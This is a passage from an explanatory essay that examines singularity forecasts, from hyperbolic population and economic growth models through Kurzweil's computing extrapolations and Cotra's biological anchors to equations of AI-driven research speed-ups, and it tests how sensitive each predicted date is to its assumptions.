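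On this account, the world economy has mostly grown at a steady rate, with two abrupt accelerations rather than a continuous one. Each new growth mode was a hundred or more times faster than the one before, and each mode had increased output by a factor of a few hundred when the next one took over. If both patterns hold once more, another mode should arrive within about a century, and the world economy would then double every one or two weeks. Hanson thought the evidence only weakly suggested this.

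The main weakness is that there have been only two transitions. Growth sped up roughly 250-fold with farming and 140-fold with industry, and two ratios are too few to show whether they follow a rule. The timing also does badly on Armstrong and Sotala's test of whether a prediction would hold if the past had been slightly different.

The fitted numbers are also a little odd. Output that doubles every six years grows by about 12% a year, more than twice the world economy's growth rate in its best decades after the Second World War. Doubling every two weeks would multiply output 67-million-fold in a year. If the new mode also ended after output had grown a few hundredfold, it would last about four months. This doesn't prove Hanson wrong, but his forecast extrapolates a long way from a pattern with only two examples.

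It is difficult to tell from data of this quality whether a few exponentials or a single hyperbola fits better, because a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last, looks much like a hyperbola when plotted over a long period. Recent work suggests that a single hyperbola is too simple. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko examined population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population at first grew exponentially, at about 0.03 per cent a year. Growth then slowly accelerated and became hyperbolic only around 1700.

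The von Foerster formula, run back to 10,000 BCE, gives a growth rate of less than a hundredth of one per cent, about a quarter of the rate Yakovenko found. If he is right, the hyperbola describes roughly the last three centuries before the 1960s, not the whole of civilisation. Extrapolating from that period gives a singularity in 2030, close to the date in the 1960 paper. Two analyses can therefore agree on the date but disagree about nearly all of the history that supposedly supports it.

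If growth follows a single hyperbola, it should be speeding up now, and a slowdown needs explaining. Hanson's account treats decades or centuries of steady industrial growth as normal, and the next acceleration could come with little warning in the growth figures.

### Roodman's random hyperbola

A single smooth curve cannot account for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in 2020. He names Kremer and Hanson as influences, but used estimates of gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

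Roodman's model adds random shocks to hyperbolic growth. A good shock makes the economy larger, which makes it grow faster, so a shock in one century affects all later ones. Roodman chose the settings that made the historical record most probable, then ran the model forward from 2019 many times with different shocks. Almost every simulated economy eventually reached infinity. The median date was 2047, with individual dates spread over decades.

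This is a clear improvement on a bare date with a margin of error. Readers can also check the model against history by measuring how surprising each observation was given the earlier ones. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model would have predicted, and growth in recent decades has been slower. The model treats each shock as independent of the last, but real shocks seem to last a long time, so the range of dates is probably too narrow. Like the 1960 margin of five and a half years, the range also leaves out the chance that the economy has stopped following this kind of curve.

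Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks, and he notes that a model which includes natural resources can end in collapse. He accepts that the recent slowdown may reflect useful ideas getting harder to find, but replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. This is a fair answer to the claim that acceleration is over for good, but it doesn't support the predicted date, because some past slowdowns lasted for centuries.

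### How much time is left

A short calculation shows why all these dates are so fragile. Let x be the size of a population or an economy, and suppose that it grows according to the equation

x' = k x^(1+b)

Here x' is the amount added per year, and k and b are positive constants. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, g = k x^b, so b measures how strongly the growth rate rises with x. Doubling x doubles the growth rate if b is 1 and raises it by about 41% if b is 0.5. If b were 0, growth would be exponential.

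To find the time until x becomes infinite, add up the time needed for each small increase. An increase of dx takes dx / (k x^(1+b)) years, and these times get shorter so quickly that the infinite sum is finite. It comes to 1 / (b k x^b), and since k x^b is just the present growth rate, the answer simplifies to

time left = 1 / (b g)

The size of the population has dropped out. Only the strength of the feedback and the growth rate today remain.

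| Growth rate today | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% a year | 235 years | 118 years | 78 years |
| 2% a year | 100 years | 50 years | 33 years |
| 3% a year | 67 years | 33 years | 22 years |

If b = 1, which is Kremer's value and very nearly von Foerster's, growth of 2% a year, about the rate of the 1960s, puts the singularity 50 years away. Growth of 0.85%, about the current rate, puts it about 118 years away. The 68-year difference is less than 1% of a 12,000-year record and would be too small to see on most charts. But it matters to somebody deciding what to study or how to save for old age, because the event could come in their middle age or so late that only their grandchildren might see it.

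Ancient population data barely help to narrow down the date. Moving von Foerster's date of infinity 68 years later, with the rest of the formula unchanged, lowers the formula's population for 10,000 BCE by about 0.6% and for the year 1 by about 3%. Both changes are far smaller than the errors in the population estimates. The figure for 1900 falls by about 35%, which is large enough to notice easily. Almost all of the information about the date therefore comes from the last century or two. Adding another ten thousand years of data, or even a million, makes the date little more certain, although the longer record looks more impressive.

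The long record is best used to estimate b, with g taken from today's statistics. But b comes from a time when more output meant more people, so the calculation is valid only if the same feedback still operates. Even then, the uncertainty is large. With growth of 2% a year, a b of 1 leaves 50 years, while the b of about 0.55 from Roodman's fit to world output leaves 91.

Roodman's median date, 2047, was 28 years away when he made the forecast. With b at 0.55, and ignoring the random shocks, a singularity 28 years away requires the world economy to be growing by about 6.5% a year already. It was actually growing by about 3%, which would put the singularity 61 years away, around 2080. The dates differ because Roodman's model calculates the expected growth rate from the size of the economy and does not use recent growth rates. Choosing between them depends on whether one trusts the twelve-thousand-year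 pattern or the latest figures more, which the pattern itself cannot settle.

The same formula can test whether growth is still hyperbolic. If it is, the growth rate rises just fast enough for the time left to shrink by one year every year, so the calculated date stays the same. If growth is exponential, the time left stays constant and the date moves one year later every year. If the growth rate is falling, the date moves later by more than a year every year.

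World population fails this test badly. With b = 1, the growth rate of 2.28% in 1963 gives a date of about 2007. The rate of roughly 1.2% that DataReportal reports for the start of the 2000s gives a date in the 2080s, and the rate of 0.83% in 2026 gives about 2147. The predicted date therefore moved 140 years later between 1963 and 2026. Anyone who makes this kind of forecast about AI could publish the same calculation every year, and readers would see quite soon whether the date was stable.

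### What a long trend can support

The failure of one date does not show that growth will continue at its present rate, and the long record is good evidence against assuming that it will. Around 1800 there were about a billion people. Someone who assumed then that population would keep growing at the slow pace Yakovenko found in early history would have expected fewer than 1.1 billion today. In all of the models, growth is now far faster than it was for most of the past, and the uncertainty about ancient numbers is far too small to overturn this. Growth has sped up enormously at least once, and probably more than once, so a forecast that rules out any further acceleration needs an argument too.

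The record is much less useful for identifying causes. In his survey of growth models, Sandberg describes one by the political scientist Rein Taagepera in which population, technology and non-renewable resources all affect one another. Population grows hyperbolically at first. If resources run out early, it levels off and probably declines. If recycling becomes effective soon enough, hyperbolic growth continues for longer. If the population becomes large while resources are still plentiful, growth continues at a different but still super-exponential rate. Because all three outcomes share the same early history, someone living in the hyperbolic period could fit the curve perfectly and still not know which outcome would follow.

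Sandberg also quotes a more constructive reading, in which a singularity in such a model is a sign that the system must change to another kind of behaviour before the date arrives. World population did change in this way, through a fall in fertility that came about sixty years before the predicted date. On this reading, the 1960 paper was right that growth could not go on as before, but it could not have shown whether the change would be famine, birth control or something nobody had thought of.

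The link to AI depends on why the old feedback broke. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that it broke because extra wealth stopped producing extra people, and therefore extra researchers. The industrial revolution only partly made up for this, since machines could replace manual labor but not inventors. AI might restore the feedback by turning money directly into researchers. If so, hyperbolic growth would resume, with computers rather than population growth supplying the researchers, and the past sixty years would have been an interruption.

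The idea that AI systems add to research as extra people once did is coherent, but it is more specific than anything in the long-run growth curves, so the curves cannot confirm it. All but the last few years of the data come from a world in which only people did research. Testing the idea requires measuring what AI systems contribute.

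## Dates drawn from decades of computing progress

Computing has a much shorter history than the world economy but far better data. From that data, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. A computer passes the test if a judge exchanging text messages with it and a person cannot tell them apart.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

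Kurzweil tracks price-performance, the calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, rather than the number of components on a chip, as Moore did. This lets him follow the trend back to machines built before chips existed. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he says that four "paradigms" of computing came before Moore's law: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. The replacement assumption in his law of accelerating returns, set out in a 2001 essay, implies that another technology will also take over from the silicon chip when it reaches its limits.

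He also expects the trend to steepen. In Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine*, he says price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The *Singularity is Near Appendix* gives a simple model of this. In the model, computing power depends on knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates faster when computers are more powerful. This loop alone produces exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the doubling time keeps shrinking and growth becomes super-exponential, though it never reaches infinity.

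AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind 2045:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will be spending about $10^12 a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines will add at least 10^26 calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, or 10^16 for each of ten billion people.
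4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. A year's new machines will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the fourth step because he thinks the changes of the early 2030s won't be profound enough. AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billionfold advantage rather than equality. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) compares the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past. The threshold is therefore a matter of judgement, and a different judgement would have produced a date in the 2030s from the same data. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel keeps the year 2045 but presents the event as people connecting their brains to AI and becoming a million times more intelligent.

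Kurzweil's 2029 date depends on software as well as hardware, and he called the software "even more critical". He expected researchers to develop it by studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and he thought working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts points out that he never converted this progress into a number of years or compared it with progress in hardware.

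### What a thousandfold error does to the date

Nobody knows how many calculations per second it takes to match a brain. This matters less than one might expect. If an estimate is too low by some factor, the hardware trend needs extra doublings to make up the difference:

delay = doubling time × log₂(error)

A thousandfold error takes almost exactly ten doublings.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Doubling every year | Doubling every 1.5 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
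|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too high. He predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020, according to a timeline in Computerwoche's *ray kurzweil it will be everything*. In a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, David Honigmann reports that a dollar bought about 12 million calculations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion by the time of the review. At that price, $1,000 buys roughly 5 × 10^13, about 200 times less than the forecast, although counting the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips specialise in would narrow the gap. Honigmann's figures also imply a doubling roughly every year and a half, so a 200-fold shortfall amounts to a delay of eleven or twelve years.

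The doubling time matters much more for the 2045 date. Going from 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s to 10^26 in the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings in about fifteen years, or one every six months. Starting from Kurzweil's most optimistic figure for the early 2030s, about 10^20, would still require a doubling every nine months. At the pace of the past two decades, thirty doublings would take 45 years and put his singularity in the late 2070s. The 2045 date therefore depends on the doubling time getting shorter, as he predicted, which has not happened so far.

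The formula also doesn't account for missing ideas. More hardware eventually makes up for a bad estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody can calculate how many doublings would make up for not knowing how to write the software. In *The Reality Club* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002), the AI pioneer John McCarthy agreed that human-level AI would come, but objected to putting a date on it because it still needed fundamental conceptual advances. He wrote that it might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take that long.

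People can easily skip this step from hardware to intelligence without noticing. Honigmann cites research by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing and AI, as showing that AI improves just over fourfold a year and could be more than 1,000 times as powerful by 2029. But the fourfold figure Epoch published at the time measured the computing power used to train leading systems, not what those systems could do.

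### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised this step in a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045, mainly because of the "complexity brake", meaning that each advance in understanding a natural system tends to reveal that the next level is more complicated. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the brain differs from a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, because evolution shaped every brain structure for a particular job.

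Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain's design must be much simpler than the finished brain. The human genome, once compressed, holds about 50 million bytes, far too few to specify every connection, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns. He also disputed that software improves slowly. On one industrial planning problem, better algorithms had produced a 43,000-fold speed-up in fifteen years, compared with about a thousandfold from better hardware.

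Engineers built today's leading systems in a way neither side expected, by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data without first understanding or copying the brain. This is closest to the "from scratch" route, which Allen and Greaves thought was making little progress. They may well be right about the brake on scientific understanding, and researchers still only partly understand how these networks work, but that did not hold back the engineers building them. Kurzweil was right that the software would arrive roughly in step with the hardware, though brain scanners had little to do with it.

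### Modis and the S-curve

Other critics dispute the hardware trend itself. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), the physicist Theodore Modis argues that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. He uses the logistic curve, in which growth is proportional to the amount already achieved multiplied by the amount still to come. Growth is therefore fastest at the midpoint and then slows towards a ceiling.

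Modis tried to estimate how far away the ceiling is. An exponential and its matching S-curve differ by about 15% once growth reaches 13% of the ceiling, and he thought most people would notice the difference by then. In oil production, population and transistor counts, he found that growth began to seriously affect society when it reached between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. He concluded that such trends have at most a fourteenfold increase left, far too little for a singularity. He estimated that Moore's law had at most an eightfold increase left.

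Kurzweil accepts that each trend will eventually level off, but says this will happen too late to matter, and that a new S-curve begins when an old one ends. Modis replies that a larger S-curve encloses the whole series and levels off too. That is probably true in a finite universe, but it leaves the height of the larger ceiling unknown. The physical limits that Sandberg describes are very high. For example, a one-kilogram object a metre across could in principle store around 10^43 bits.

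The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate early because it barely affects the early part of the curve. At 1% of the ceiling, an S-curve and an exponential differ by only about 1%, so the data cannot show whether growth has a hundredfold or a millionfold left to go. Transistor counts passed Modis's limit within about a decade. He allowed for eightfold growth when the largest processors had around three billion transistors, which put the limit at about 25 billion. Thorstad gives a figure of 114 billion for 2022, more than four times that limit, although the chip with that count joins two pieces of silicon.

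Modis also fits S-curves to lists of historical milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that an exponential trend would have produced major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he counted none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), he uses a different list of fourteen milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. He now places AI at the peak of the curve and expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050, with smaller effects.

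The result depends so heavily on what counts as a milestone that one debatable entry can reverse it. Modis assumes that all fourteen milestones are equally important and calculates the complexity each one added as a constant divided by the years until the next. The last few gaps on his list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, which could mean that the acceleration is starting to ease. But if someone counts the smartphone and the first big successes of deep learning, around 2012, as a separate milestone, the 28-year gap between the internet and AI splits into 17 and 11 years, and change is speeding up as fast as ever.

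Kurzweil's charts have the same problem. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), much of the complexity data in his book came from Modis's early research, so the two drew opposite conclusions from similar lists. The paper argues that faith in S-curves deserves as much scrutiny as faith in exponentials. A reader quoted in *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* suspects Kurzweil of choosing technologies that fit his law, but names none that don't.

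### Quiggin on falling prices

The economist John Quiggin takes Moore's law seriously but asks how much of the economy it can affect. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, reprinted in *Singularity review repost* (Quiggin, 2012), he notes that a haircut takes as long as it did a century ago and that many Americans travel more slowly than a generation earlier.

Quiggin's answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is roughly the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1%. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on computing and its share of the economy grows. If they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, and computing becomes a nearly free good in an otherwise ordinary economy. Quiggin calls a constant share a knife-edge because it requires an elasticity of almost exactly one.

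Quiggin thought the elasticity of demand was slightly above one, and he did not rule out very fast growth. In communications, technical progress had jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% once the sector became digital. But he also thought the elasticity might stay close to one, because many problems may follow the pattern Thorstad describes in weather prediction, where steady gains need exponentially more computing power.

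Kurzweil's law assumes the more favourable case, because one of its premises is that success attracts more resources. Quiggin still regards the question as open. He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle placing superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". In November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he applied the argument to current spending on AI. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could take over the economy. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work unchanged, investors will lose most of the money they put into data centres. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but says nobody can tell which will happen.

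This is mainly an argument about economic growth. AI could greatly speed up AI research while services such as haircuts take as long as ever. But the research needs chips, and companies will stop buying more of them if customers don't pay for the results.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a much more careful version of the hardware argument. "TAI" means transformative AI, or AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it, whereas Kurzweil had compared brains with the computers people could buy.

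Cotra used six biological anchors to estimate the amount of computation needed. The smallest is the 10^24 operations a human brain would perform through childhood and early adulthood, at 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The largest, about 10^41 operations, is all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution. Three anchors in between combine brain size with the amount of data neural networks need, and the sixth uses the size of the genome. Cotra gave each anchor a probability, with a total of 65% on the three neural-network anchors, and left 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

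The other half of the model estimates how much computation people can afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that budgets rise until they reach a limit set by the size of the economy. The model gave a probability for each year, with an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

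The model's uncertainty is explicit and large. Under these assumptions about prices and algorithms, and with a fixed budget, the smallest and largest anchors give dates about seventy years apart. The median therefore depends heavily on how the anchors are weighted, which is a matter of judgement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs, and that an AI system's needs depend on algorithms nobody has invented yet. He also noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, the same interval that forecasters always give for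 AI according to an old joke.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the framework for setting rough bounds on the date and did not expect it to pinpoint a year. This defence is reasonable, because if even a computation as large as evolution's becomes affordable within a century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI will take longer. But if the framework cannot pinpoint a year, its median does not provide most of what people wanted from it.

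In a 2022 update, Cotra moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research now seemed sufficient and might be easier to train. In a published discussion in late 2023, Cotra estimated that AI able to do almost all remote work was about thirteen years away.

Cotra's original forecast assumed that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every two and a half years, which was much too slow. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that it had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, that cuts the requirement by a factor of about 180, compared with four at Cotra's rate. Yudkowsky was right that new algorithms could overwhelm a comparison with biology, but because Cotra had written down a rate, other people could measure the actual one and correct the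 forecast.

### Where the trends stand in 2026

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The growth comes from both cheaper computation and higher spending. If price-performance is still doubling every year and a half, each contributes a factor of about 1.6 a year. The growth in spending cannot last, because at 60% a year spending would rise more than a thousandfold in fifteen years, which no economy could pay for unless AI had already made it enormously larger.

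The cost of using AI is falling much faster. Epoch's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. At 13-fold a year, a thousandfold error in a cost estimate would move a predicted date by less than three years. But this trend only shows how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper, not when AI will first do something new. It also makes Quiggin's question more pressing, because spending on answers of a given quality stays constant only if customers buy thirteen times as many each year.

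Kurzweil's replacement assumption has held up in a modest form. In a comment on Quiggin's 2012 repost, John Mashey pointed out that Intel's processors had reached about three gigahertz around 2002 and had barely become faster since. Engineers have kept improving price-performance without yet needing a successor to silicon, by putting more processors on each chip and moving AI to graphics chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

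Events have also supported the broader idea that more computing power would bring more general abilities. Training bigger networks on more data has worked far better than McCarthy, Allen or Greaves had reason to expect, and the 2029 forecast now looks much less eccentric than it did in 2005. $1,000 still buys far less computation than Kurzweil predicted, but companies made this progress by training their systems on billions of dollars' worth of chips. The price of a brain's worth of computing was therefore a poor guide to when capable AI would arrive.

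The 2045 date has less support, because price-performance would have to start doubling two or three times as fast as it has since 2005. AI systems might achieve this by designing better chips, or make it unnecessary by finding better algorithms, but a chart of past hardware prices cannot show how much AI will speed up either kind of research.

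## What the equations of self-improvement settle

A chart of past hardware prices shows what researchers achieved with human brains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking Kurzweil why one of his charts continued Moore's law unchanged past the date when a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to hold the pace of progress fixed. He argues that each generation of chips takes more knowledge to design, and that researchers have so far met this rising difficulty with unchanged brains, so smarter or faster researchers ought to progress at a different speed.

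He therefore asks how much extra thinking a system gets back when it puts its thinking into better hardware or algorithms. His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. That surplus was enough to double the neutron count every two minutes, until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. If the average had been 0.9994, the count would have died away.

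If more thinking yields little improvement, self-improvement stalls. Suppose a million units of work produce a gain equal to the base-10 logarithm of a million, which is 6 units. Adding those 6 units to the original million raises the gain to only about 6.000003, and later rounds add practically nothing. If each round produces slightly more than it uses, AI speeds up economic growth gradually. If each round produces much more than it uses, and does so quickly, an explosion follows.

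Chess programs show the poor returns on computing power that Thorstad describes, but humans, with about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, seem to get much more than four times the practical benefit. Yudkowsky argues for large returns, partly because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from earlier ancestors to *Homo erectus*. This shows that brains did not become ever harder for natural selection to improve, but it is only weak evidence about engineers and algorithms. His more useful conclusion is that no single law of growth covers all these cases. Forecasters should therefore model what causes the improvement instead of choosing a favourite historical curve.

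### The standard model

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. As Ord presents it, the equation is

A' = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually means the efficiency of software, or how much work AI can do on the same chips.
- A' is the amount by which A improves per year.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
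- λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Jones took λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed team would improve technology by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage falls as technology advances.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to exponential growth in the number of researchers. When research labour grows exponentially, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast, where λ/β is the returns to research.

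Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

A' = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = k A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

Here k is δ C^λ, which stays constant as long as nobody adds chips. Better software adds λ to the growth exponent r because it supplies more labour, and subtracts β because it leaves harder problems to solve.

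If r is 1, the solution is ordinary exponential growth, A = A₀ e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. For any other r, it is

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1−r) k t

When r is below 1, the right-hand side keeps rising and A eventually grows like a power of time, such as t² when r is 0.5 or t¹⁰ when r is 0.9. When r is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at a finite date, at which A becomes infinite. The time until then is 1 / ((r − 1) g), where g is the initial growth rate. This is the formula for the time left in hyperbolic population growth, with r − 1 in place of b.

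The table shows what happens if the first doubling of A takes one year.

| Growth exponent r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 512 years | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 23 years | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | no limit |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times | 32 days | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 17 hours | 2 years |

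The exponent r is above 1 exactly when the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1. In that case, each doubling of research input more than doubles the technology. Since the technology is now also the workforce, the next doubling of research comes sooner.

The notation is a trap here. Ord writes r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, but Chan and colleagues write r for the ratio λ/β, and so do Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. The average values that Chan and colleagues use, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, hide the difference, because both versions of r come to about 1.39. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the ratio is 2 but the exponent is only 1.3. Anyone who put the 2 into the growth equation would get a singularity in less than a third of the correct time. (A λ of 1.40 is odd in itself. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, although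 Jones assumed the opposite.)

### One number for all of AI

The step L = CA is open to doubt, depending on what A measures. If A measures how efficiently a given system runs, the step is simple arithmetic, because doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies that the same chips can run. If A measures how capable the systems are, the step requires assuming that a more capable system can do the work of proportionally more researchers, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Ord points out that the efficiency version describes an explosion in labour rather than in intelligence. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since the same AI systems could also work on becoming smarter.

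Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard model lets quantity replace quality without limit. In that model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits A into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of that work it does per unit of computing power.

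Efficiency and capability cannot replace each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. If AI did 80% of the tasks at unlimited speed and no task could substitute for another, research would become only five times as productive. With the limited substitution that Tadepalli assumes, it could become at most about 60 times as productive. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips are spread across all of them, so each task gets less computing power. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research, and growth keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

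This makes an explosion harder because two conditions have to hold, but easier because automation doesn't have to be complete. In Tadepalli's model, which never reaches full automation, growth can still accelerate without limit if the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. So a forecaster who shows that some tasks will always need people has not ruled out an explosion, which also depends on how fast the list of tasks that need people shrinks.

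### Solomonoff and Moravec

Computer scientists wrote equations of this kind decades before economists studied the subject. The simplest example is Ord's version of Solomonoff's model, in which computer speed doubles after 2 years, then after 1 more year, then after another half a year and so on, reaching infinity after 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years. This corresponds to a growth exponent of 2 in the standard model.

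The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumed that the price of computing halved every four years and that the rate of decline was proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. Spending on AI adds machines to the community, and each dollar adds more of them as prices fall. If the yearly budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times longer because falling prices make up for most of the missing money.

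Solomonoff expected affordable machines to match the human community around 2025, which puts the infinity around 2036. The equations cover only the 11 years in between. The starting date depends on hardware prices and on someone finding a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take anything from one year to fifty. He concluded only that the scientific community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, and did not take the infinity literally. He admitted that continued price falls depended on technologies nobody had discovered yet, for which there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

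In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) showed that changing one assumption can turn exponential growth into a singularity. He assumed that every fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a constant rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, the growth exponent rises from 1 to 2 and the model has a singularity. According to Sandberg, Moravec thought this was far too optimistic and tried several weaker links between knowledge and speed, many of which still led to a singularity.

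Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out how the date depends on the exponent. If A starts out growing at 100% a year, it becomes infinite after one year with an exponent of 2, after ten years with 1.1 and after a hundred with 1.01. A forecaster who knows only that the exponent is above 1 therefore knows almost nothing about speed.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

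In these models, growth either ends in a singularity or is at most exponential. Ord shows that these are the only outcomes because the equation is written as a power of A. A more general equation is A' = f(A), where f can be any function. The time A takes to rise from its present level to infinity is the sum of dA / f(A) over all the small steps on the way. If the sum is finite, there is a singularity. If the sum is infinite but f grows faster than A, growth outpaces every exponential without ever reaching infinity.

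Kurzweil preferred an equation of this second kind, A' = k A log A. He found it hard to justify an exponent above 1, but thought growth could have two separate sources, as in a computer network. When the number of users doubles, twice as many people benefit, while the value to each rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Ord gives a similar example for research, in which each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grows.

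This equation gives double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. With k at 1 and time in years, a quantity that starts at 2.7 reaches 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three. The difference between this and a singularity would hardly matter to anyone living through it. Ord regards the case as narrow, because growth would fall below double-exponential if ideas got even slightly harder to find. Double-exponential growth becomes much more likely once a model accounts for how long each round of improvement lasts.

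### The shortest possible loop

Fermi's reactor took two minutes to double its neutrons only because about 0.6% of them emerged late. If the multiplication factor of 1.0006 had applied to the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Each round would have been over a thousand times shorter, with the same return per round.

The generation time matters just as much in the Solomonoff example, which reaches infinity only if rounds keep shrinking to months, then days, then microseconds. If no round can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers have to train and test each new system, the first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but every later one also takes 3 months.

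| Years elapsed | No minimum | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | no value | 512 |
| 8 | no value | 2.1 million |

From the fourth doubling on, growth is exponential, by a factor of 16 a year. There is no longer a singularity, but growth by a factor of two million within eight years would still be an explosion by any ordinary standard.

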